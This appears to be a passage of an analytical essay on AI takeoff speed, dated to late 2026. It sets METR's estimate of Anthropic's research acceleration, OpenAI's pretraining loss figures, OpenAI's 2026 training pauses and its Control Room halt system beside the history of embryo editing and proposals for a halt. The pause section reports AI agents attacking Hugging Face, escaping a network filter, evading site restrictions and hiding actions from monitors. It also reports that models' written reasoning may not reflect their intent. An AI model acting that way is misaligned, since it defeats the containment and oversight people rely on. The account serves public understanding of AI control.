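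They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents became available. In September 2026, the loop was therefore about 60 percent as strong as it needed to be. AI was speeding up research, but progress would have slowed if companies had stopped adding people and chips.

This conclusion depends heavily on *r*. If *r* is 2.1, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, which the loop has already passed; if *r* is 0.7, it rises to about 22 percent. The 9 percent figure is also weak because it relies on engineers' own estimates of how much faster they work. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to increase, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

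An acceleration could also stop soon after it starts. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from code that AI can improve and half comes from a design that it can't improve. Even if AI eliminates the first half, the total cost falls only by half. The code itself may also have limited room for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip by using more of the capacity. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which would produce growth spurts followed by pauses.

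For the same reason, AI might get much better at AI research, programming and mathematics without getting much better at running a business or a biology laboratory. AI could then improve very quickly on tests while economic growth barely changed.

### Naam's objection

In *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014), the technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam argued that AI improving AI would not lead to a hard takeoff. He pointed out that superhuman intelligences already improve their own hardware. Intel, for example, combined thousands of engineers with a vast number of computers, and used each generation of chips to design the next. This produced decades of steady exponential growth but no hard takeoff.

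Naam also argued that the work needed to create a mind probably grows faster than the mind's intelligence, so that a mind of intelligence 2 takes more than twice as much work as a mind of intelligence 1. If the work grows with the square of the intelligence, for example, *r* is 0.5. Each doubling of intelligence then takes twice as long as the one before, and a self-improving AI gradually slows down.

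The Intel example has the same weakness that Yudkowsky found in Engelbart's laboratory, because people still had to do the difficult thinking even with better tools. Intel also could not copy its engineers, whereas an AI company can run more copies of its best AI researcher whenever its software becomes more efficient.

Naam's argument about difficulty is stronger. On the Epoch index, difficulty rises exponentially, which is even faster than the square, because every 6.5 points require 2.7 times as much efficiency or computing power. But a mind with a higher score may also be exponentially better at research. The loop speeds up only if each point adds more to research ability than to the difficulty of the next point. Each point adds 9 percent to ability and 15 percent to difficulty, so on these figures Naam is still right that the loop would slow down without outside help. The gap is small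 enough, though, that one more generation of models could close it.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

Asking engineers how much AI helps them is an unreliable way to measure how much it speeds up AI research. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer. Those tools are now obsolete, but people still have difficulty judging their own speed. In May 2026 METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with too few people and questions that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

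METR then studied results directly at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

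The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. The comparison included models that Anthropic had never released, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes how useful it was to know the date each model became available to most employees. Outsiders see only release dates, and by the time a model is released, its developer may already have spent months using it to help build the next one.

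Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges that the company is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, although it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate was about 1.7 before the latest unreleased models were included, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

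METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). If the pace has doubled, AI would be adding 0.8 of the old pace, and without AI Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

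The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on which reasonable choices one makes in the analysis, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may train its models less specifically for tests than its rivals do. The tests mostly have clear answers, unlike much real work.

Outsiders cannot check the reasoning either. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that would help most in deciding whether Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic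 estimate is right.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

A model company's progress can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's scores on the public Epoch index started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale RL to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, since they were not good enough at the time. Anthropic had no such speedup in 2024 but had one of similar size in late 2025, and it may simply have made the same improvement a year later.

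Before METR's assessment, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered similar possibilities. Anthropic might have been catching up after a slow period, or it might have brought future progress forward by using an unusually large amount of computing power on one round of training. METR's confidence about computing power counts against the second, but catching up remains plausible.

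If a single change of method caused the speedup, Anthropic's progress should settle at about twice the old pace, whereas if AI is causing it, the pace should keep rising as the models improve. Another year of data would help to show which explanation is right, as would publishing the redacted evidence. For now, METR's estimate of 80 percent is an informed guess by people who saw more of the evidence than its critics did.

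The cause also matters for policy, because Anthropic has promised to treat "dramatically accelerated progress" as a warning. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company will consider this threshold met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told potential investors that it "may imminently" do so.

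In August, Anthropic had said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version of the same document to calculate a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but says those models may already have crossed the early warning threshold. The uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3, so a threshold of exactly 2 gives the company a lot of room to decide when the warning applies.

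### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI released a different kind of evidence on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as building a better compressor, or equivalently a better predictor, of a very large body of data. Pretraining loss, which OpenAI reports as log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options for the next piece of text. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 2.1 options.

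overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's record, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to the 0.70–0.68 range in five to six months, compared with about three years at the old rate.

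But AI is not improving seven times as fast, because loss leaves out everything a model learns from RL. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously. Similarly, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of ability.

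Pretraining at OpenAI had also been unusually slow before it sped up. gw argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the fall in loss since February also came from the work of those two years, then spread over the whole period it is about 0.06 a year, which is between two and three times the earlier rate rather than seven times. The earlier rate is low because it includes the two stalled years.

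The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test uses only a small amount of text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models split text into pieces, which can affect the score. But that change came in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026.

gw's explanation seems at least as good as AI-driven research for the size of the jump, since it accounts for the timing with events that people outside OpenAI already knew about. It is less good at predicting what comes next. Stored-up ideas run out, and if loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027, something else must be driving it. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as that year.

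Pachocki wants companies to use loss as a speed limit. Each would stop at an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but sees drawbacks in a limit based on loss. A company that reached the limit could put more effort into RL, which loss does not measure and which brings its own alignment problems. It could also spend the pause finding better training methods, then move faster once the pause ended.

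### How long the takeoff might last

Forecasters disagree partly because some estimate when AI will take over AI research, while others estimate what happens afterwards.

Cotra calculates that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out. He projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), of the research group Forethought, estimated that after full automation, software progress would have about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten.

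| Forecast | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20 percent of tasks | AI can do all tasks | 3 years (median) |
| Cotra, naive extrapolation | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Under a year |
| Todd, extrapolation | November 2026 | Anthropic's research nearly automated | About a year |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | AI research fully automated | At least three years of further progress | Under a year (60 percent likely) |
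| A cautious view reviewed by Sarma and colleagues | AI research fully automated | Superintelligence | A decade or more |

The extrapolations rest on very little data. A doubling of pace over a single year is as consistent with a one-time jump as with continued acceleration. But forecasters have also underestimated the pace. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and Mowshowitz thinks events are several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. This is a reason to be less confident in any forecast of a slow takeoff that assumes the loop will stay weak.

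Nobody has yet observed AI efficiency growing as fast as a hard takeoff would require. For the whole series of doublings to fit into four weeks, the first would have to take about three days with an *r* of 1.2, or about eight days with an *r* of 2. Efficiency that triples every year takes more than seven months to double, and even efficiency that grows tenfold every year takes more than three and a half. AI researchers would therefore have to double efficiency at least 13 times faster than now, with the same chips. They would also have to avoid months-long training runs. Companies could shorten those runs by using efficiency gains to train the same model faster, but so far they have mostly used the gains to train better models.

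A takeoff of between one and several years fits the measurements better. Bostrom would call most of that range moderate, and Vinge would call it soft. It is much faster than embryo selection could achieve and much slower than Yudkowsky's week. People would have time to step in if they knew what was happening. But the models that matter most for the next cycle are the ones companies use internally before release, and METR learned about Anthropic's internal models only because the company invited it in.

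## Stopping in time: embryo editing after 2018 and OpenAI's 2026 training pauses

Stepping in also takes the power to halt the work, which people have used at least once on each path. In 2018 Chinese authorities stopped a scientist who had edited the genes of human embryos, and in 2026 OpenAI twice paused training of its most capable models.

### The first gene-edited children

On 25 November 2018 *MIT Technology Review* revealed that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, was trying to create gene-edited babies. Within hours he announced in online videos that a woman had already given birth to edited twin girls. On 28 November he presented his data at a scientific summit in Hong Kong and disclosed a second pregnancy.

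The experiment's stated purpose was to protect the twins from HIV, which their father had. The team used CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of the virus need to enter cells. One twin had changes in both copies of the gene and the other in only one, and none matched the natural mutation known to protect people. Clinics can already stop an infected father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm, so editing exposed the girls to risks for very little benefit. Mice without CCR5 learn better, which led to speculation that the edit might affect the twins' minds. When asked about this in Hong Kong, He Jiankui said he opposed editing for enhancement.

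| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2017 | He Jiankui's team starts recruiting couples, using a forged ethics approval |
| April 2018 | He Jiankui tells some American scientists about the first pregnancy |
| October 2018 | The twins' mother gives birth |
| 25 November 2018 | The public learns of the experiment |
| 29 November 2018 | China's science ministry orders the work to stop |
| 30 December 2019 | A Shenzhen court convicts He Jiankui and two colleagues |
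| 1 March 2021 | Implanting an edited embryo becomes a specific crime in China |
| April 2022 | He Jiankui leaves prison |

The court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, then about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. China's health ministry had prohibited this use of edited embryos since 2003, but its rule carried no criminal penalty.

Parliament closed that gap in two steps. A new civil code, in force from January 2021, requires medical work on human genes and embryos to follow the law and respect ethical standards. An amendment to the criminal law, in force from March 2021, made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the worst cases.

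The government ordered a halt four days after the news broke. By then, He Jiankui's team had been at work for 20 months and the twins had already been born. The second pregnancy continued, and a third edited child was born in 2019. The Associated Press later obtained emails showing that the Nobel laureate Craig Mello had learned of the first pregnancy in April 2018. Mello told He Jiankui that he disapproved, but he did not alert the public.

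To protect a particular child, someone must intervene before a doctor transfers the embryo, so the twenty years the child would take to grow up don't help. Those years only give people more time to stop a takeoff, and the twins will not turn 20 until October 2038.

### The law in 2026 and the companies testing it

Most countries with relevant policies prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, as He Jiankui did. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) found such policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited the practice, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly allowed it.

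| Country | Rule on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Longest prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| China | A crime since 2021 | 7 years |
| United Kingdom | Prohibited; the law allows only mitochondrial donation, which replaces a small, separate part of the DNA | 10 years |
| Canada | A crime since 2004 | 10 years |
| Germany | A crime since 1991 | 5 years |
| United States | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may not consider an application for a trial | No offence specific to embryo editing |

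The American rule is the weakest of the five. It is a clause that Congress first added to the annual budget in December 2015 and has to keep renewing. It blocks the legal route to a clinical trial but lets companies edit embryos in the laboratory with private money, unless a state forbids it.

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their call is not binding. Their members develop treatments for existing patients, so they have a commercial interest in keeping edited babies from discrediting the field, though that doesn't make their safety concerns wrong.

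Several start-ups moved toward embryo editing that year instead. Preventive, led by the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington, raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could safely prevent inherited disease. Manhattan Genomics, co-founded by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, announced a similar aim. A third company, Bootstrap Bio, was more open about eventually wanting to enhance children. Preventive said it would not attempt a pregnancy unless its research showed the method to be safe.

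In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. It named Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among the company's backers. Bootstrap Bio had considered Honduras. A national ban can't stop clinics abroad, though it can make parents and doctors think hard before travelling to one.

### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI announced the first of its pauses on 18 August 2026. In July one of its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tightened security and monitoring.

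The pause covered one stage of training for one group of models. After the two weeks, OpenAI was doing smaller training runs and tests, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. Many research jobs involving Astra also had to wait until they met the new security rules. The public heard about the pause only when OpenAI chose to announce it, and nobody outside the company could check it.

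The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, was broader. It began with a research model that was supposed to answer questions using a stored copy of the web. The model found a gap in the filter for internet addresses and used it to contact a chatbot outside the company. In its safety argument for the run, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

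TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A model writing 50 words a second would produce about 450,000 words in that time.

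OpenAI then stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped using them with tools in its research. This wider pause seems to have begun several days after the escape. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates it to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also misbehaved on government websites. If so, other runs may have continued for up to five days, and the full pause lasted less than a week.

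The pause did not cover less capable models or any other AI company. OpenAI planned to start a new run with better alignment, so it did not resume training the model that had escaped.

Before restarting, the company set teams of AI agents to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says OpenAI fixed the flaws it found. It also describes an earlier review in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, discovered a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since closed the gaps affecting its main safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

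### A halt in 35 seconds

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system to replace the shutdown that failed. The system tracks research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how Control Room halts a job. Automated monitors examine a model's reasoning and actions, and if they find a serious problem, they send the job's number to Control Room. A person can also order the halt. When the job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, all connected jobs lose permission until it is working again.

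This design is better than an off switch that has to work at the critical moment, because a failure stops the models instead of leaving them running. By November it covered all of OpenAI's research on its most capable models, and the company was extending it to other research. Public products have separate arrangements. Control Room also cannot stop a copy of a model that somebody has moved to other computers, since that copy would not need OpenAI's permission to run.

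The human part of the process is much slower than the halt itself, which takes 35 seconds. Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. Together these steps can take an hour, about 100 times as long as the halt. In September, when the alert arrived in 15 minutes, a working Control Room could have ended the run less than 20 minutes after the escape.

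A pause can only help with problems that someone has noticed. The monitors read the model's written reasoning, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that this reasoning does not always reflect what the model is trying to do. OpenAI says it designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning. Outsiders have also learned of problems late. An OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government statistics site in June, and TechSpot notes that the authorities heard about it only in September.

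### Response time and cycle time

Whether a response is quick enough depends on what it has to stop. The table compares five responses with the 20 years an enhanced child needs to grow up, a three-month AI training run and the 100-hour takeoff that Vinge thought possible.

| Response | Time taken | Against a 20-year childhood | Against a three-month training run | Against a 100-hour takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
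| China's order to stop He Jiankui's work | 4 days | 0.05% | 4% | 96% |
| He Jiankui's conviction | 13 months | 5% | 4 times as long | 95 times as long |
| China's new criminal offence | 27 months | 11% | 9 times as long | 197 times as long |
| Stopping OpenAI's September run by hand | 2.8 hours | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Control Room | 35 seconds | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.01% |

*The Chinese times start when the public learned of the experiment, the September time starts with the model's escape, and the Control Room time starts with the halt order.*

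The law was fast enough for embryo editing. Within 27 months, before the twins were old enough for school, prosecutors investigated, a court reached a verdict and parliament rewrote the criminal code. Nine successive AI training runs, each producing a more capable model, would fit in the same period. Even the four-day order would come 96 hours into a 100-hour takeoff.

Of the responses in the table, only a halt built into the company's own computers would work at every speed, and even that depends on how fast the AI thinks. Yudkowsky considered it physically possible for a mind to run a million times as fast as a person's. To such a mind, 35 seconds would feel like 405 days, almost exactly as long as China took to convict He Jiankui. No current model is nearly that fast, but a thousand copies of one working in parallel could still do a lot in 35 seconds if the task were easy to divide.

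A ten-year moratorium on edited pregnancies would delay the first edited adults by half a childhood, while a ten-year moratorium on new AI training would prevent about 40 consecutive three-month runs. Because AI cycles are so much shorter, an AI moratorium doesn't have to last as long to hold back the same number of them, but each month of delay in agreeing to one lets far more development go ahead.

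### The pioneers' warning and the antitrust suit

While OpenAI's second pause was under way, a group of leading AI researchers and policy experts published a white paper about this shortage of time. According to Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, its contributors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern neural networks. They warn that AI able to do research as well as human experts could give one developer the equivalent of millions of top researchers. In one of their scenarios, a year of progress takes only weeks.

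"Once an intelligence explosion begins," they write, "the window for action may close." They want governments to be able to see how far companies have automated AI research, and to pause or slow it. They also suggest mandatory incident reports, independent evaluators and safety requirements for testing powerful systems.

The group is not certain that an explosion will happen, because a shortage of computing power, work that is hard to automate, diminishing returns or slow training runs could each prevent it. Their advice still makes sense, because a government would need months or years to set up the powers they describe and could not do so during an explosion that lasts weeks. Notably, people with senior jobs at the companies are asking for outside control over their own work.

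Those companies may face legal risk if they slow down together. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) notes that agreement could be hard to reach. On 18 September, two days before the research model's escape, chatbot subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers allege that the leaders' public support for slower development amounts to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

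Antitrust law generally targets agreements, so a company that pauses alone, as OpenAI did a few days after the suit, runs little legal risk. A joint pause carries more risk, even though it would solve the problem that makes each company reluctant to stop. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. If the case takes as long as He Jiankui's trial did, and antitrust cases often take longer, the companies will go through several rounds of training before they know what they are allowed to agree on.

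### Does a ban only hand the lead to someone else?

The record on embryo editing mostly counts against Vinge's 1993 argument that forbidding a technology with military or economic value only ensures that somebody else gets it first. In June 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a biologist in Moscow, said he wanted to follow He Jiankui in producing gene-edited babies. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature that October, and he did not go ahead. By the end of 2025, seven years after the twins' birth, nobody else had announced an edited child.

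Secret births remain possible, since He Jiankui hid a pregnancy from the public for months. But a few hidden children would not give any country a lead. Racing to edit embryos would also bring little benefit now. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can avoid it by choosing among their embryos, and any wider economic benefit is at least 20 years away. A scientist who breaks the ban risks prison and a ruined career. The interest in Honduras and the Emirates suggests that Vinge's argument would be stronger if editing could reliably raise intelligence.

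His argument fits AI better because AI gives its owner an advantage within months. President Trump used a version of this argument in September, when he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said in August that neither company was stopping.

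But OpenAI did pause twice, accepting what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pauses are evidence against the strongest form of Vinge's claim, that competition makes any restraint impossible. We can infer little from them about a long halt or a legal ban, because both were short and OpenAI chose when each would end. The company had also just suffered embarrassing failures, which gave it a commercial reason to look careful. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

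A company that pauses alone will lose more ground if AI research speeds up. At the present pace, 11 days is about 12 percent of a three-month training run, a delay that a leading company can probably make up. If a year of progress took four weeks, as in the pioneers' scenario, a rival that kept working through the same 11 days would make progress that now takes almost five months. A company therefore loses the least ground by pausing before an explosion begins, when companies and governments have the least evidence that a pause is needed.

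## The proposal to halt AI and enhance people first

Yudkowsky and Soares want every company to stop developing frontier AI, the most capable kind, until there is a safe way forward, which could take decades. By comparison, OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted two weeks at most. During the halt, biologists would look for ways to raise human intelligence, and some of the people they enhanced would work out how to build a superintelligence with good aims. If the plan worked, a soft takeoff led by people would replace a possible hard one.

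### Stop first

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the second step in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book. They think alignment is not impossible, but that today's researchers are far from solving it and cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only seems to work. Alchemists who believed they had learned to turn lead into gold had the same trouble, but a mistake with superintelligence might kill everyone, so researchers would need to know beforehand whether a design will work.

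They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann could manage this. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes, but they would notice when they were making excuses for a favourite idea, and would expect a plan to succeed only when it really would.

AI companies propose instead to have AI do the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be dangerous, and that those researchers could not check its solution. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can check a solution for them, but nobody has defined "good aims" precisely enough to use in Lean, so it helps only with the parts of alignment that people can state as mathematics.

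Humans, by contrast, come "pre-aligned", in Yudkowsky and Soares's phrase. A modestly smarter person would have much the same brain and emotions as everyone else. Enhanced researchers would only need to understand minds well enough to design a superintelligence, instead of growing one through training as companies do now. They would not have to become superintelligent.

Yudkowsky and Soares insist that enhancing people cannot work alongside an AI race. Even if today's AI helped biologists produce people well beyond Einstein's level, those people probably could not solve alignment quickly while companies competed to build superintelligence. Solving it would take many such people, working for years or decades. They write that making people smarter does nothing to prevent a disaster in 2028 or 2032.

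They also want people who dislike enhancement to support the halt anyway and argue about enhancement later. They consider enhancement the most promising of several options, but they are unsure it would work and say they are not experts in the biology. The case for a halt therefore doesn't depend on enhancement working, but if enhancement failed, the halt would have no obvious end. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, similarly gives a pause top priority in *New cause area*, but adds that in the long run "you still need an out".

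The proposal to halt AI also rests on unproven premises. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. If alignment turns out to be fairly easy, a long halt would delay decades of medical and economic progress for little extra safety.

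### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky favoured working on AI over enhancing humans. He had considered both at the start of his career and chose AI mainly because he did not expect enhancement beyond the human range to arrive in time. He feared that the biology would take too long and that regulators would not approve human experiments. He added that even geniuses need years to learn their field. He refused to leave alignment to enhanced people who might appear too late. However, he said he might switch if someone found an easier, safer and sufficiently powerful method.

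He did not think a halt was realistic either. He wrote that giving up a dangerous technology tends to require an "impossible unanimous strategy", because a single holdout can defeat it. He has since reversed his position on both whether to stop AI and who should solve alignment.

Others had suggested the newer position long before. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of MIRI's strategy, recalls advising Yudkowsky's institute in 2004 to publicise the dangers of unsafe AI and plan for intelligence amplification. Dai later proposed a plan very close to Yudkowsky and Soares's current one: use cloning or embryo selection to produce people of von Neumann's ability, and try to delay all significant AI work until they grew up.

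Yudkowsky changed his position more because alignment research had failed than because biology had succeeded. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by the institute's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, describes a research programme that began in 2017 and that its leaders judged to have largely failed by the end of 2020. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were then more capable than some staff had expected, and the public and politicians took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

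MIRI therefore made policy and communication its priorities. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. If governments would not agree to that, it wanted them at least to build the legal and technical means to impose a halt later. Bourgon thought such efforts "very unlikely to save us", but considered every other plan even less likely to do so.

Bourgon also reports that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer think people should attempt alignment at their present level of ability. At the time, their example of enhancement was uploading, while their 2025 page is mostly about biotechnology. Bourgon adds that regulators would find it hard to judge when AI had become safe enough to continue, but could recognise successful enhancement much more easily.

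Yudkowsky's old objections to biological enhancement still apply, because it remains slow and heavily regulated. A halt only makes the delay acceptable, because AI would not advance while people were being enhanced.

### How long the halt would have to last

By Millidge's timeline, the first large group of enhanced people would start work between 2060 and 2075. If they then needed 10 to 30 years to solve alignment, a halt that began in 2027 would have to last 43 to 78 years.

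Commenters on Benson-Tilsen's essay *HIA and X-risk part 2* disagree about how quickly genetic enhancement could be developed. (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, and X-risk for existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster.) One thinks that spending $200 million to $1 billion could plausibly make strong enhancement technically possible within five to ten years. The first enhanced children might then finish their education in the late 2050s. Another guesses about 50 years, because a lightly modified generation would have to grow up healthy before anyone tried larger changes. The slower estimate fits the proposal better, since Yudkowsky and Soares want enhancement to proceed slowly for safety.

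The longer a halt has to last, the more likely it is to fail. If an international agreement had a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 45 percent chance of lasting 40 years and a 36 percent chance of lasting 50. Being able to end the halt safely ten years earlier would therefore raise the chance that the agreement lasts long enough by about 9 percentage points. Benson-Tilsen estimates a much smaller benefit. He thinks reaching that point in 40 years instead of 50 might reduce existential risk by about one percentage point, even if AGI would probably otherwise arrive within 15 years.

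Better algorithms would weaken the halt too. A limit on the size of training runs restricts computing power but not software efficiency. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a run at the limit would accomplish 243 times as much after five years. Progress would surely slow without large experiments, but even doubling every five years would multiply efficiency 256-fold over 40 years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research on algorithms as well.

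Benson-Tilsen divides AI research into "Red" and "Blue". Red research scales up proven ideas in large data centres, which inspectors can find. Blue research looks for new ideas, often on ordinary computers, and is hard to detect or even define. Enhanced people would speed up Blue research most, because it depends more on difficult ideas than on money or equipment. The halt might become harder to enforce the longer it lasted and the better enhancement worked.

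Past halts offer little guidance for one lasting half a century, but support for some restraint has grown. In the autumn of 2026, MIRI noted that AI company heads and more than a thousand employees had called for a potential industry-wide slowdown, which would be a much weaker measure than the proposed halt.

### Would a much smarter person stay sane?

In 2008 Yudkowsky warned that moving a brain further from its natural design would increase the risk of insanity, because the brain's parts evolved to work together within narrow limits. He thought it would be riskier to raise a Nobel Prize winner beyond the human range than to raise an average person to an IQ of 140, a level at which plenty of people live normal lives.

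But he also thought only the second would help much. If a method merely produced more people as able as the cleverest alive, it might be easier to find someone that clever who already exists and persuade them to work on the problem. Enhancement therefore becomes useful at roughly the level beyond which there is no evidence about safety.

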